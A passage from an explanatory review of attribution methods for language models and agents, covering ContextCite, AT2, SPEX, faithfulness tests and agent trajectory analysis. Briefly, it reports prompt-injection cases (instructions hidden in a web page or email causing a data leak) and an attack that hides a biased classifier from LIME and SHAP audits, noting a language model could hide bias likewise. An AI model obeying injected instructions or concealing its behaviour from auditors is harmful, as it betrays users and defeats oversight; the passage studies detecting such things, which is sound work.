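| Questions about a paragraph (SQuAD), Llama 3 | 56.4 | 57.0 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

All three versions of MExGen beat PartitionSHAP in seven of the eight combinations. Leave-one-out, the simplest version and the one that needs the fewest runs, came close to the other two in every combination. The test may favor leave-one-out somewhat, because removing a few top-ranked passages from an otherwise complete text is close to what leave-one-out does.

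The researchers also asked models to rank the parts of an article by their importance for the summary they had just written. On CNN/Daily Mail, DeepSeek-V3's ranking scored 13.5, compared with 14.1 for C-LIME. The gap was wider on XSUM, where the scores were 10.5 and 12.7. When the test used log-probabilities, the ranking by Granite 3.3, a much smaller model, scored 9.5 on XSUM, about half of C-LIME's 18.9.

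### ContextCite

Leave-one-out needs a run for every sentence. ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed, can manage with fewer runs than there are sentences. It works as follows:

1. The software makes random versions of the document, keeping or deleting each sentence with equal probability. About half of the document is missing each time.
2. It rescores the original answer, or one statement from it, on each version and converts the probability to log-odds.
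3. It fits a linear surrogate with Lasso, which sets most of the coefficients to zero. The remaining coefficients are the attribution scores.

In one example, Llama 3 answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. An ordinary regression would need at least 99 runs to determine 98 scores and a constant, but ContextCite used 32. Lasso can work with fewer runs when only a few sentences matter, which seems to be common. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted the sentences whose removal changed the probability of a statement at least twofold, and they usually found only a handful, even in long documents. The Antarctica example had two such sentences, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of their separate effects.

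The method also handles repetition better than leave-one-out does. Apart from Lasso's shrinkage, it is the same equal-weight linear fit that gave A and B a score of 3 each in the loan example. But the fit can't represent the overlap between A and B, so the overlap acts like noise. With 32 runs, the estimates would typically be off by half a point or more.

To test ContextCite's surrogate, Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted new random sets of sentences. For each version, they added up the scores of the remaining sentences, then compared the ranking of these sums with the ranking of the actual probabilities. The rank correlation was high for both models and on all three datasets, which covered summaries and two kinds of question answering. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and a measure of similarity in meaning. Using 256 runs sometimes improved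 its results further.

This shows that the surrogate can predict what happens when about half of the sentences are missing. It is less direct evidence about deleting a single sentence, which a user who doubts one source might care about.

ContextCite can also help find instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page for a model to obey. In tests where such an attack had changed the answer, ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction first more than 95% of the time.

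### AT2 learns to predict deletions from attention

ContextCite trains a new surrogate for every answer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, which trains a surrogate once and reuses it for other prompts. AT2 relies on attention weights, which the model computes anyway.

Each attention block in a transformer contains several heads, which work in parallel and have separate attention weights. Some heads are much more informative than others. When a model answered a question about the shortest field goal in a football game, one head attended strongly to the three distances in the text, while others attended to words with no obvious connection. Averaging all the heads mixes useful and useless weights together. AT2 instead learns a coefficient $\theta_h$ for every head and calculates the score of a passage $s$ as

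$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_h \theta_h\, a_h(s)$$

where $a_h(s)$ is the total attention that head $h$ pays to the passage, averaged over the tokens of the answer. During training, the software blocks random parts of the input and adjusts the coefficients until the scores predict how the probability of the answer changes.

Training AT2 used 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, or 64,000 runs. After that, scoring a new answer from Llama 3.1 8B took less than half as long as one ordinary run of the model. If ContextCite needs 32 runs per answer, AT2 takes less total computation after about 2,000 answers. AT2's scores were about as good as those from surrogates fitted separately for each answer, even when it had learned its coefficients from a general collection of instructions rather than from the task being tested.

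AT2 uses attention weights only to predict the effects of deletion, so it avoids part of the old dispute over attention. Its predictions can still be wrong for unusual prompts, and performing the deletion would reveal the error. Like gradient methods, AT2 needs access to the model's internals.

### SPEX and ProxySPEX look for combinations

Like Shapley values, the scores from all of these methods can't show that two features overlap or have an effect only in combination. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress", which a model that judges film reviews correctly treats as praise. Methods that score single words give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", which is puzzling because neither word is praise on its own.

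SPEX fits a surrogate that also has terms for combinations. The loan example shows what such a surrogate looks like. Let $s_A$ be +1 if sentence A is present and −1 if it is absent, and likewise for B and C. This formula reproduces all eight values in the example:

$$v = 5.5 + 1.5\,s_A + 1.5\,s_B + s_C - 1.5\,s_A s_B$$

The last term represents the overlap, and its size, 1.5, is exactly how far off the best linear surrogate was for every version of the application. A common measure of fit, $R^2$, is the share of the variation in the outputs that a surrogate accounts for. $R^2$ is 0.71 for the linear surrogate and 1 with the extra term. It is only 0.42 when the Shapley values are used as a surrogate, because they divide up a total and are not meant to predict every coalition.

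A formula of this kind is called a Fourier transform, and one exists for any model. The important terms are hard to find because 100 features have about 79 million combinations of up to five. SPEX relies on the observation that only a few of these matter. It chooses its deletions so that the terms fall into groups, most of which contain at most one large term. It then changes the deletions systematically and tracks when the large term in each group changes sign. The pattern of signs identifies the features in that term's combination. Error-correcting codes use the same mathematics to recover a message from a noisy signal.

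SPEX can score combinations of features for inputs with about 1,000 features, while earlier methods could handle only about 20. It reconstructed model outputs up to 20% better than methods that score each feature separately. But it needs about 20,000 model runs for 100 features, which is too many for routine use with a large model.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces this number roughly tenfold by also using the finding that when a combination of features is important, the smaller combinations inside it usually are too. If "never", "fails" and "impress" matter together, then "never" and "fails" probably matter as a pair. ProxySPEX deletes features at random and trains a set of decision trees to predict the model's output. Trees suit the task because each branch splits on one feature and then another, building large combinations from smaller ones. The method then extracts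 the Fourier terms directly from the trees, and about 200 terms are usually enough.

Butler and colleagues found that ProxySPEX reconstructed outputs about 15% to 25% better than a linear Lasso surrogate on average. The advantage grew with the number of runs, since a linear surrogate eventually stops improving because it cannot capture combinations. However, the tenfold reduction in runs compared with SPEX was measured on a small model that classifies film reviews and a model that matches images with captions. The evidence that important combinations contain smaller important ones comes from the same two tasks, with 20 samples. The researchers also tested ProxySPEX on two question-answering tasks with Llama models, where it again beat Lasso.

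### What it costs to explain 20 sentences

For a prompt of 20 sentences, the number of runs ranges from less than one to more than a million.

| Method | Runs of the model |
|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 1,048,576 |
| Leave-one-out | 20, plus one for the full prompt |
| C-LIME, with 5 to 10 runs per sentence | 100 to 200 |
| ContextCite | 32 in its cheapest tested setting |
| ProxySPEX | about 170 to 690 |
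| AT2 | less than one, after 64,000 for training |

The ProxySPEX range comes from applying the paper's rule, two to eight times $n\log_2 n$ runs, to a shorter prompt than those it tested. At one second per run and one run at a time, exact Shapley values would take 12 days and ContextCite about half a minute. All the counts assume that the analyst can rescore the original answer, and they can be many times higher if the interface returns only text.

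For a prompt of this length, ContextCite looks like the best starting point if log-probabilities are available. It takes only 11 more runs than leave-one-out and is much less likely to miss a fact that the prompt repeats. The analyst can then delete the top-scoring sentences, separately and together, to check for overlap. ProxySPEX makes more sense for a prompt with hundreds of features, where nobody could guess which combinations to check.

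Captum, an open-source library for PyTorch models, implements the older methods leave-one-out, exact and sampled Shapley values, LIME and KernelSHAP for language models. According to Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes*, LIME and KernelSHAP produce scores only for the whole answer, while the other methods can also score each generated token. By default, the target score is the log-probability, but users can switch to the probability. Nguyen found with Integrated Gradients that this switch can change how the tokens rank, so a published explanation should state which setting the analyst used.

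## Whether the scores can be trusted

Two attribution methods can give different scores for the same output, and nobody knows the true scores. Researchers therefore test the scores indirectly, by checking predictions that should hold if the scores are right.

### Tests of faithfulness

In the most common tests, the analyst removes or adds features one at a time, from highest score to lowest, and records the target score after each step. If the ranking is good, the target score should fall quickly as features are removed (a deletion test) and rise quickly as they are added to an empty input (an insertion test). Sarpong and Commey describe two shorter versions. Comprehensiveness is the drop after removing only the top few features, and sufficiency is the drop when only the top few remain.

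The loan application shows how these tests can conflict. Sentences A and B both report the missed payments, and C reports that the applicant rents. The table shows how much the log-odds of "Reject" rise compared with an empty application.

| Ranking | After each deletion (start: 8) | After each insertion (start: 0) |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (Shapley values) | 8, 2, 0 | 6, 6, 8 |
| C, A, B (deleting one sentence at a time) | 6, 6, 0 | 2, 8, 8 |
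| A, C, B | 8, 6, 0 | 6, 8, 8 |

The ranking A, C, B is the best for insertion and the worst for deletion when results are averaged over the three steps. Once A is in the text, B adds nothing, so C should come next. But removing the missed payments requires deleting both A and B, so those two should go first. If the deletion test stopped after one step, C, A, B would be the best ranking. Passing a test therefore shows that a ranking suits one way of removing features. It shows nothing about the size of the scores, because scores of 300, 200 and 1 produce the same ranking as 3, 2.9 and 2.

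For generated text, Nguyen adds that the test should remove only features that could receive a score, and should measure the same target score that the method explained. If the interface returns only text, the test has to compare newly written answers. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026), the model writes once from the selected sentences alone and once from everything else. A second model then judges whether each new text supports the original statement. Removing the right sentences had a limited effect for every method, because a model can write plausible text from memory.

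An analyst can delete new random sets of features, rather than deleting features in ranked order, and check whether the scores predict the results, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues did for ContextCite. This tests the size of the scores as well as their order, at least for deletions like those in the test. A poor result doesn't always mean the scores are wrong, because Shapley values aren't meant to predict the output for every set of features.

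Analysts can also test a method by planting a cause, so that they know the right answer. They might hide an instruction in a document, or train a model on pictures of two objects in which only one determines the label. This comes closest to checking the scores against a known answer, but planted causes tend to be strong and isolated. A method that finds a hidden instruction may still miss a weak association between renting and default. The test also works only if the model uses the planted cause in the way the analyst assumes.

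One way to test stability is to reword the prompt without changing its meaning. If the answer stays the same, the scores should barely change. Passing shows that the scores don't depend on accidents of phrasing, but a method that always gave the first sentence the top score would pass too. A method may also fail because the model reached the same answer in a different way. Scores should sometimes change abruptly. Fokkema and colleagues proved that methods whose scores change smoothly can give wrong advice near the point where a decision flips, because the right advice changes abruptly there.

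Some evaluations check whether the attribution scores add up to the change in the target score. Sarpong and Commey note that methods with completeness, such as SHAP, pass this check automatically, so passing it doesn't show whether SHAP's scores are any good.

### Prompts with holes in them

Deletion tests and perturbation methods share a weakness because both run the model on inputs unlike its training data. A language model learns from whole sentences. If an analyst deletes every third word and the probability of "Reject" drops, the missing words may have mattered, or the model may be reacting to broken text.

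This risk depends on what the analyst removes. Deleting whole sentences is fairly safe, because a loan application without one of its sentences is still an ordinary loan application. Deleting single words is riskier, and so is deleting the whole prompt, which perturbation methods do whenever they use an empty prompt as the baseline.

One remedy is to train a new model on data without the top-ranked features, so that it learns to handle the missing features, and see how much accuracy it loses. But, as Krishna, Han and colleagues point out in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), people often use attribution methods on models they have no access to. The result also describes the new model, not the one that made the decision.

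*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) applies the remedy during the model's original training. It calls scores faithful only if they predict the effects of a set of changes to the input, within a stated tolerance, and if the model was trained on changes of that kind. A model trained on many masked prompts should respond sensibly to a mask. This approach suits a developer building a new model, but it doesn't help a bank that uses an existing one.

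Zhao and Shan responded with a softer test. It scales the attribution scores to between 0 and 1, keeps each token with a probability equal to its score, and measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change. Huang and Chan (2026) found a flaw in this test in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. A method that gave every token a score of 0.9 would keep 90% of the prompt, so the model's predictions would hardly change and the method would appear excellent at finding sufficient evidence, even though it had not ranked the tokens.

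Their correction makes every method keep the same expected share $\pi$ of the $m$ tokens, by raising all the scores $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$ chosen so that

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 keep half of the tokens on average. To keep 40%, the software sets $\alpha$ to about 1.6, which turns the scores into 0.84, 0.33 and 0.03. The order stays the same, and methods with high and low average scores can now be compared fairly.

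This makes comparisons fairer but doesn't really answer the original objection. Each random version of the prompt still has zeros in place of the dropped tokens' embeddings, so the model still receives text with gaps.

### Early results that shook confidence

The first major doubts about attribution scores came from work on images. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods that shade each pixel of a picture by its attribution score. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, until nothing learned was left. An explanation of what a network has learned should change completely when everything it learned is removed.

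Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced almost the same maps throughout the randomization, while the maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed. With Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers. But positive and negative scores had changed places, and the correlation with the original signed scores fell to zero almost at once. Both methods multiply by the input, so the image remains visible in the map whatever the network does.

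In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so a network could only memorize them. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the handwritten digits. The researchers compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using any model.

Later work narrowed the conclusion. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that randomizing the model's weights changed the scores from every method that left the gradients unmodified. Guided Backpropagation modifies them by setting negative gradients to zero during backpropagation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome also depends on the task. On images made from several objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right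 object and passed the test. So a failure can reflect the test images as well as the method. A pass proves little, since scores that depended on the weights in some meaningless way would also change.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a dishonest developer could exploit unnatural inputs. For tables of data, LIME adds random noise to each column and SHAP mixes values from different people, and the resulting records look quite unlike real ones. The researchers trained a detector to tell them apart and built a classifier with two behaviours:

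$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks real} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $f$ is a biased rule and $\psi$ is a harmless one. On COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, $f$ predicted a high risk of reoffending for every African-American defendant and nobody else. The harmless rule used a made-up column unrelated to race. Since LIME and SHAP mostly query the classifier with artificial records, most of the predictions they receive come from the harmless rule.

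LIME ranked the made-up column first for every defendant in the test set. SHAP no longer ranked race first for 84% of them. On a German credit dataset, where the biased rule used only gender, the corresponding figures were 91% for LIME and 85% for SHAP. The classifier built to fool SHAP agreed with the biased rule for only 91% of the COMPAS defendants and 80% of the German applicants, because its detector sometimes misclassified real people as artificial records. The version built to fool LIME always agreed with the rule.

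The attack matters more to auditors than to a bank that wants to understand its own model. Auditors can counter it by comparing outcomes for different groups on real applications, where the classifier has to discriminate to serve its purpose. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a technical defence. A language model could in principle hide a bias in the same way, though whole-sentence deletions would be harder for it to detect than noisy tables.

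Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had seen attribution methods disagree about the same prediction. One had seen a loan denial where one method scored a bankruptcy as a factor for the denial and another scored it as a factor against.

They then compared six methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients, on four datasets. For a network that sorted news by topic, they compared the 11 words each method ranked highest. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the positions held the same word. Two random rankings would reach about 2%, since the average text had 44 words. This measure is strict, because swapping two adjacent words counts as two disagreements. The rank correlation over all words was higher, at 0.4 to 0.6 between LIME and the other methods and 0.2 to 0.4 for KernelSHAP. Agreement also depended heavily on the choice of features. On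 photographs divided into patches, LIME and KernelSHAP had a correlation of 0.90, but Integrated Gradients and a related method had a correlation of 0.001 over single pixels.

Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because the methods measure different things. The greater worry is that practitioners often have no principled way to choose between conflicting explanations. When Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists such explanations and asked how they would choose, 86% of the answers amounted to either an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or "I don't know".

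Agreement between attribution methods doesn't show that their scores are correct, because the methods can share a flaw. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods part of a model's training objective. This spares users from having to choose between conflicting explanations, but the explanations could still be wrong.

### Tests on models that write text

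These early experiments used classifiers, most of them small by current standards. In recent tests on language models, attribution scores were informative but still had several of the old problems.

Nguyen's rankings from Integrated Gradients usually beat random orders in a deletion test, and did so for 78% of generated tokens in an insertion test. These results are encouraging, but a method could beat a random order just by identifying which tokens carry content.

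It is still hard to say which method is best. Huang and Chan compared their own method, Grad-ELLM, with attention, several gradient methods and a perturbation method on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. When they controlled for the share of words kept, Grad-ELLM did well in tests that removed high-scoring words, but no method dominated in tests that kept them. Some earlier rankings may therefore reflect how many words each method happened to keep.

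The direction of an effect seems harder to get right than its size. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to 116 patterns of activity inside a language model, not to words in a prompt. The researchers then changed each pattern (a technique called steering) and measured the effect on the output. For a linear classifier using these patterns, those with larger SHAP scores tended to have larger effects, with a modest correlation of 0.26. But the sign of the score had no significant relation to the direction of the effect (−0.05). A small neural network gave similar results. The linear classifier's own weights predicted the direction much better, with a correlation of 0.41. If the same were true of words in a prompt, a loan officer could put some trust in SHAP's list of important sentences, but much less in whether each one had counted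 for or against the applicant.

Some failures are specific to language models. For example, Trinh and colleagues found that scores were unreliable for facts the model already knew. A classifier of newsgroup posts has far less outside knowledge to use.

### Complete scores and nearby changes

Better software might fix some of these problems, but others follow from the mathematics. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, a paper that the journal PNAS published in 2024, studied questions about nearby changes. An applicant might ask whether a slightly higher income would help, and an auditor might ask whether the model responds to a certain feature at all. The theorem has four premises:

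- The method is complete, so its scores add up to the whole change from the baseline.
- The method is linear. If the model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear.
- The feature can vary around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the range the question is about.
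- The class of possible models is rich. Whatever a model does inside that range, the class contains others that do the same there and something different outside it. Neural networks of moderate size qualify, and linear models don't.

Suppose a user reads the scores and decides whether the model has a certain behaviour, such as a risk that falls as income rises. Sensitivity is the probability that the user detects the behaviour when it is there, and specificity is the probability that the user rightly rules it out when it isn't. Both refer to the worst case over all models in the class. The theorem says that for every possible way of reading the scores,

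$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip reaches 0.5 on both, so no way of reading the scores comes with a better guarantee than guessing.

An example with one feature shows why. Suppose a bank's model scores applications by income alone. The applicant earns \$40,000 and the baseline is \$60,000. Two versions of the model give these scores:

| Income | \$38,000 | \$40,000 | \$42,000 | \$60,000 |
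|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Model 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

By completeness, income has an attribution score of 2 − 5 = −3 in both models, yet a \$2,000 raise would help the applicant under the first model and hurt them under the second. The general proof uses the same method with models that depend on only one feature, so that linearity and completeness together determine that feature's score. Changing such a model outside the range in question can then give the score any desired value.

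The guarantee covers the worst case, and scores might be much more reliable on a real model, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied averages. For a simple family of random curves, they proved that the score has the opposite sign to the curve's slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether the scores could show if each feature should go up or down, and if the model was sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME, which focus on the model's behaviour near the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

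The researchers recommend testing the model directly. To learn whether a higher income would help, for example, an analyst can change the income and run the model again. If an effect shows up in at least a tenth of the range in question, 22 random tries have a 90% chance of finding it. The number of runs needed grows quickly when many features can change together. For ten features and a small effect, the researchers estimate about 20,000.

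Later papers sometimes misstate the theorem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes it as a proof that no method can have both completeness and linearity, but SHAP has both.

The theorem only partly applies to prompts. Bilodeau and colleagues proved it for features that vary continuously and say it would also hold for features with more than a few possible values, but a sentence that is either present or absent has only two. The same problem can still arise with deletion, because two models can give sentence A the same Shapley value and respond differently when it is deleted. The theorem's reasoning also applies to small edits. Sentence A's score is based on comparing two missed payments with no mention of payments, so it can't show whether one missed payment would have been better than two.

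The scores can still be useful despite these problems. A bank that wants to divide the total rise of 8 among the sentences can use complete scores, which are designed for that purpose. LIME revealed that the newsgroup classifier relied on message headers. An analyst can also treat a high score as a hint and then test it by changing the prompt.

A lack of completeness is also a poor guide to a method's quality. Nguyen's rankings did well in deletion and insertion tests even though Integrated Gradients wasn't complete on the mixture-of-experts model. The theorem doesn't cover a method that isn't complete, but such a method might not answer questions about nearby changes any better.

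### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Caraker and colleagues study a different problem, which arises when features overlap. Income and the ratio of debt to income, for example, carry much of the same information. A model can rely mainly on either and predict equally well, and chance during training may decide which. Their theorem concerns global rankings, which order features by their average importance across many cases. It starts from one assumption: for any two features in a correlated group, the training procedure can produce a model that scores the first higher and another that scores the second higher. It then shows that no ranking can have all three of these properties:

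- It reflects each model, so whichever feature a model scores higher also ranks higher.
- It survives retraining, so it is the same for every model.
- It ranks every pair, with no ties. (Caraker and colleagues call this completeness, but it has nothing to do with scores adding up.)

The proof takes four lines. A ranking without ties has to put one of the two features first, say income. If the ranking stays the same whenever the model is retrained, income comes first for every model. But at least one of these models scores the debt ratio higher, so the ranking is wrong for that model. The researchers also verified the proof with Lean, a proof checker.

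The conclusion depends mostly on this assumption, so it matters how often the assumption holds. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the chance events in training. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for any pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, more than 10% of the models gave the opposite order from the majority. By this standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. One unstable pair is enough to meet the standard, so datasets with many features are more likely to meet it. Among those with at least 20 features, 93% were unstable.

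Equally plausible models rank two features in different orders when the features are both correlated and about equally important. Correlation alone isn't enough. In data from the lender Lending Club, an applicant's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but all the models ranked age as more important. In a simulation with five overlapping kinds of income, 43% of 6,602 rejected applicants would have received a different main reason from at least one of 25 equally plausible models.

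The remedy is to train about 25 models with different seeds and average their SHAP scores. Features that trade places from model to model then come out nearly tied, which is a fair description of them. On artificial data with correlations of 0.5 to 0.9, averaging reduced the share of flips from 16–19% to 3–4%. Repeating the SHAP calculation on resampled data didn't help, because the variation comes from training and not from the calculation. Close calls need more models. The paper's formula for keeping flips to 5% is

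$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the average gap between two features' scores and $\sigma$ is how much that gap varies between models. If the gap is 0.15 times the variation, the formula requires about 120 models. For one such pair in a breast cancer dataset, averaging 25 models reduced the flips only from 45% to 30%.

The average describes what models trained on the same data tend to rely on, which suits a scientist who wants to know which measurements predict cancer. But a rejected applicant was assessed by one model, so that model's own scores are the relevant ones, even if a different seed would have produced another reason. The bank can report both the average and the model's own scores, with a warning that the order of the overlapping features is unstable.

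Retraining a large language model is rarely an option, because a training run costs far too much to repeat 25 times for an explanation, and customers of a commercial model can't repeat it at all. Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset, is much cheaper. Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small model that classifies text, with five seeds and ranked the words by attention. The order was unstable for 14.5% of neighbouring word pairs, including "not" and "bad". They call this result preliminary, since attention weights aren't SHAP scores and the theorem doesn't formally cover them.

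A bank that fine-tunes a small open model could run the same check on its loan explanations. If it uses a commercial model, the nearest equivalent is to recompute the explanations when the provider releases a new version, but a new version usually differs in much more than its random seed.

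## Explaining agents that act over many steps

An agent produces many outputs in one run, and each of them affects what it reads next. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, describe a run as a trajectory:

$$\text{state}_0 \to \text{action}_0 \to \text{observation}_0 \to \text{state}_1 \to \cdots \to \text{state}_T$$

The numbers index the steps, and $T$ is the last one. The state includes the agent's plan and its notes. An action might be a search or a command to a booking system, and the observation is its result. The run succeeds or fails as a whole.

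Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a flight to Denver. At step 2 the agent looks up the customer's bookings and finds two, K7 to Boston and M2 to Denver. At step 3 it notes K7 as the booking to cancel. It then checks the fare rules for K7, works out the refund and asks the customer to confirm the cancellation of "your flight". At step 12 it cancels K7.

The error occurred at step 3, nine steps before the damage at step 12. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) points out that the step where a failure becomes visible may not be the one that most affected the outcome. The airline therefore needs to know where the run went wrong, not just which input mattered to the final command.

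### What attribution at step 12 would show

By step 12, the prompt contains everything the agent has read and written. To explain why the command contained "K7" rather than "M2", an analyst could treat each earlier message as a feature and use the difference between the two log-probabilities as the target score.

The highest scores would probably go to the agent's own messages about K7 rather than to the customer's request. This is useful, but it doesn't single out step 3. Most later messages repeat the code, so deleting the note from step 3 changes little, just as deleting sentence A from the loan application changed little while B remained. Shapley values would spread the credit over all the messages that contain the code. The scores also can't show that K7 was the wrong booking, because a correct cancellation of M2 could produce the same pattern.

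Attribution at step 3 would explain more. At that point the agent had only its instructions, the request and the list of bookings. The scores might show that it relied on the order of the list and gave little weight to the word "Denver". But the analyst has to find the faulty decision before attribution can help explain it.

### Does attribution fail on agents?

Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that execution traces, unlike attribution methods, can be used to reliably diagnose failed runs. An execution trace is a log of a run's actions, tool calls, results and recorded state.

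In their first experiment, the researchers used classifiers that sort job postings into IT and non-IT. They perturbed the inputs and checked whether the features kept their order of importance. The average rank correlation was 0.86 for a logistic regression on word frequencies and 0.61 for a small neural network. The researchers treat the higher figure as a sign that SHAP and LIME are reliable for single predictions, but it measures only stability, and stable scores can be wrong.

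They then collected traces from 50 airline customer-service tasks, with OpenAI's o4-mini as the agent, and from 33 web-research tasks, with GPT-4.1. GPT-5 acted as judge. It read each trace without being told the outcome and decided whether the run violated any of six requirements. The airline results were:

| Requirement violated | Share of failed runs | Share of successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering from errors | 68% | 68% |
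| Acting in line with the user's goal | 63% | 42% |
| Keeping track of the state | 53% | 19% |
| Using tools correctly | 32% | 45% |
| Choosing the right tool | 26% | 29% |
| Sticking to a plan | 21% | 13% |

Inconsistent state tracking, the kind of error in the Denver example, was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. Runs with this error succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without it. Incorrect tool use was more common in successful runs, perhaps because agents could recover from these mistakes.

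To apply SHAP, the researchers represented each airline run by the judge's six yes-or-no labels and trained a logistic regression to predict success from them. Goal alignment had the highest SHAP score (0.473), followed by state tracking (0.422) and correct tool use (0.415). They note that these scores show what matters across runs but not where a particular run failed.

That is true, but it follows from the study's design. The scores explain the logistic regression, whose features contain no steps or messages, so no attribution method could have found step 3 in them. The study never applied SHAP or LIME to the agent's own decisions, so it can't show that they fail there.

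The study didn't test whether the judge could locate errors either. It reports one label per requirement for each run and doesn't compare the judge's output with known error locations. The airline would know from a state-tracking label what kind of error to look for, but would still have to find the step where it occurred.

The numbers are also uncertain. The airline percentages match 31 successes and 19 failures, but the paper's results table gives 28 and 22. If the percentages wrongly count three failures as successes, the true ratio for state tracking is between 2.1 and 5.5, so the association would still hold. Even with the percentages as printed, the ratio has a rough 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 6.3.

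The web results support almost no conclusions, because only two of the 33 runs succeeded. (The paper gives the success rate as 17.39%, but 2 out of 33 is 6%.) The judge found a poor choice of tool in 48% of the failed runs and in neither successful run, and the paper treats poor tool choice as a decisive kind of failure. But even if the judge found this error in 48% of runs regardless of outcome, it would be absent from both successful runs about a quarter of the time by chance.

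The data show only that inconsistent state tracking is correlated with failure, although the paper's abstract says that it "reduces success probability by 49%". A difficult task could cause both the inconsistency and the failure, and the judge may be more inclined to find faults in a trace that ends badly. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) makes this objection to all labels that people or models assign by reading a finished transcript.

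### Attribution on an agent's own actions

Other researchers have applied attribution to what agents do. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, reveal a run to the model one message at a time and record how much each message $C_i$ raises the log-probability of the final action $a$:

$$g_i = \log p(a \mid C_1, \ldots, C_i) - \log p(a \mid C_1, \ldots, C_{i-1})$$

They then delete sentences within the highest-scoring messages to find the ones that mattered. The message scores use only one order of arrival from the Shapley calculation, the chronological one. The first mention of a fact therefore gets most of the credit and repetitions get little, which helps to find where an error began. In the Denver example, the note at step 3 should score well, but the customer's confirmation might too, because it makes any cancellation more likely.

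In one test case, an agent that was supposed to encourage frugality recommended a $1,000 chair. The method traced the recommendation to the user's earlier report that an expensive laptop had paid for itself. In another, an agent leaked private data, and the method's top-ranked sentence was an instruction an attacker had hidden in an email.

The evidence is thin because Qian and colleagues built only eight cases. The sentence their method ranked highest matched the choice of five human annotators 94% of the time, compared with 81% for both leave-one-out and ContextCite, a gap equivalent to one case in eight. Agreement with annotators also tests plausibility, since the annotators marked the sentences that seemed most likely to have influenced the agent.

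A single action can also need several explanations. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, give the example of an agent that cancels a reservation. The decision to cancel depends on the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation, while the reservation number, K7, comes from the customer's first message. Their method takes the auditor's question as input and contrasts the real action with a version that lacks the part being asked about. For "Why K7?", the alternative would be to proceed without committing to that booking.

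The method computes gradients on small open models that stand in for the agent's own model. The researchers tested it on 1,041 questions whose correct sources they had annotated. With one stand-in model, it ranked the correct source first for 38% of the questions, compared with 45% for leave-one-out and 42% for ContextCite. With two other stand-in models, it reached 57% and 54%, well ahead of leave-one-out and ContextCite. A system that combined all three and used another language model to settle disagreements reached 64.5%, compared with 60.4% for the best frontier model that read the whole transcript.

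These scores describe the sensitivity of the stand-in models, not the agent, so Liu and colleagues claim only to trace an action's basis in the visible record, not its cause inside the model. That may be enough for an auditor who wants to know where a booking code came from. The choice of method is still open. In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) annotated more than 1,300 runs and found that the performance of two simple methods varied widely across settings.

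Changing what an agent reads gives more direct evidence. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) withheld one decisive record from three agents in 43 cases. This made the agents 37 to 45 percentage points less likely to act, but they still acted in about half of the runs without the record. An auditor who saw only the original runs might not have expected them to act that often without it.

### The alternatives open to the agent

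Chaduvula and colleagues accept that SHAP or LIME can be informative at a single step. They want to add the actions the agent could have taken, the state that influenced its choice, and a way to combine the explanations of separate steps.

Researchers already have ways to list the alternatives. *Looking Is Not Picking* (2026) computes the log-probability of every tool the agent could call. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) starts from a saved point in the run, tries each permitted action and lets the agent continue. For step 3 of the Denver run, the two approaches together might give this table:

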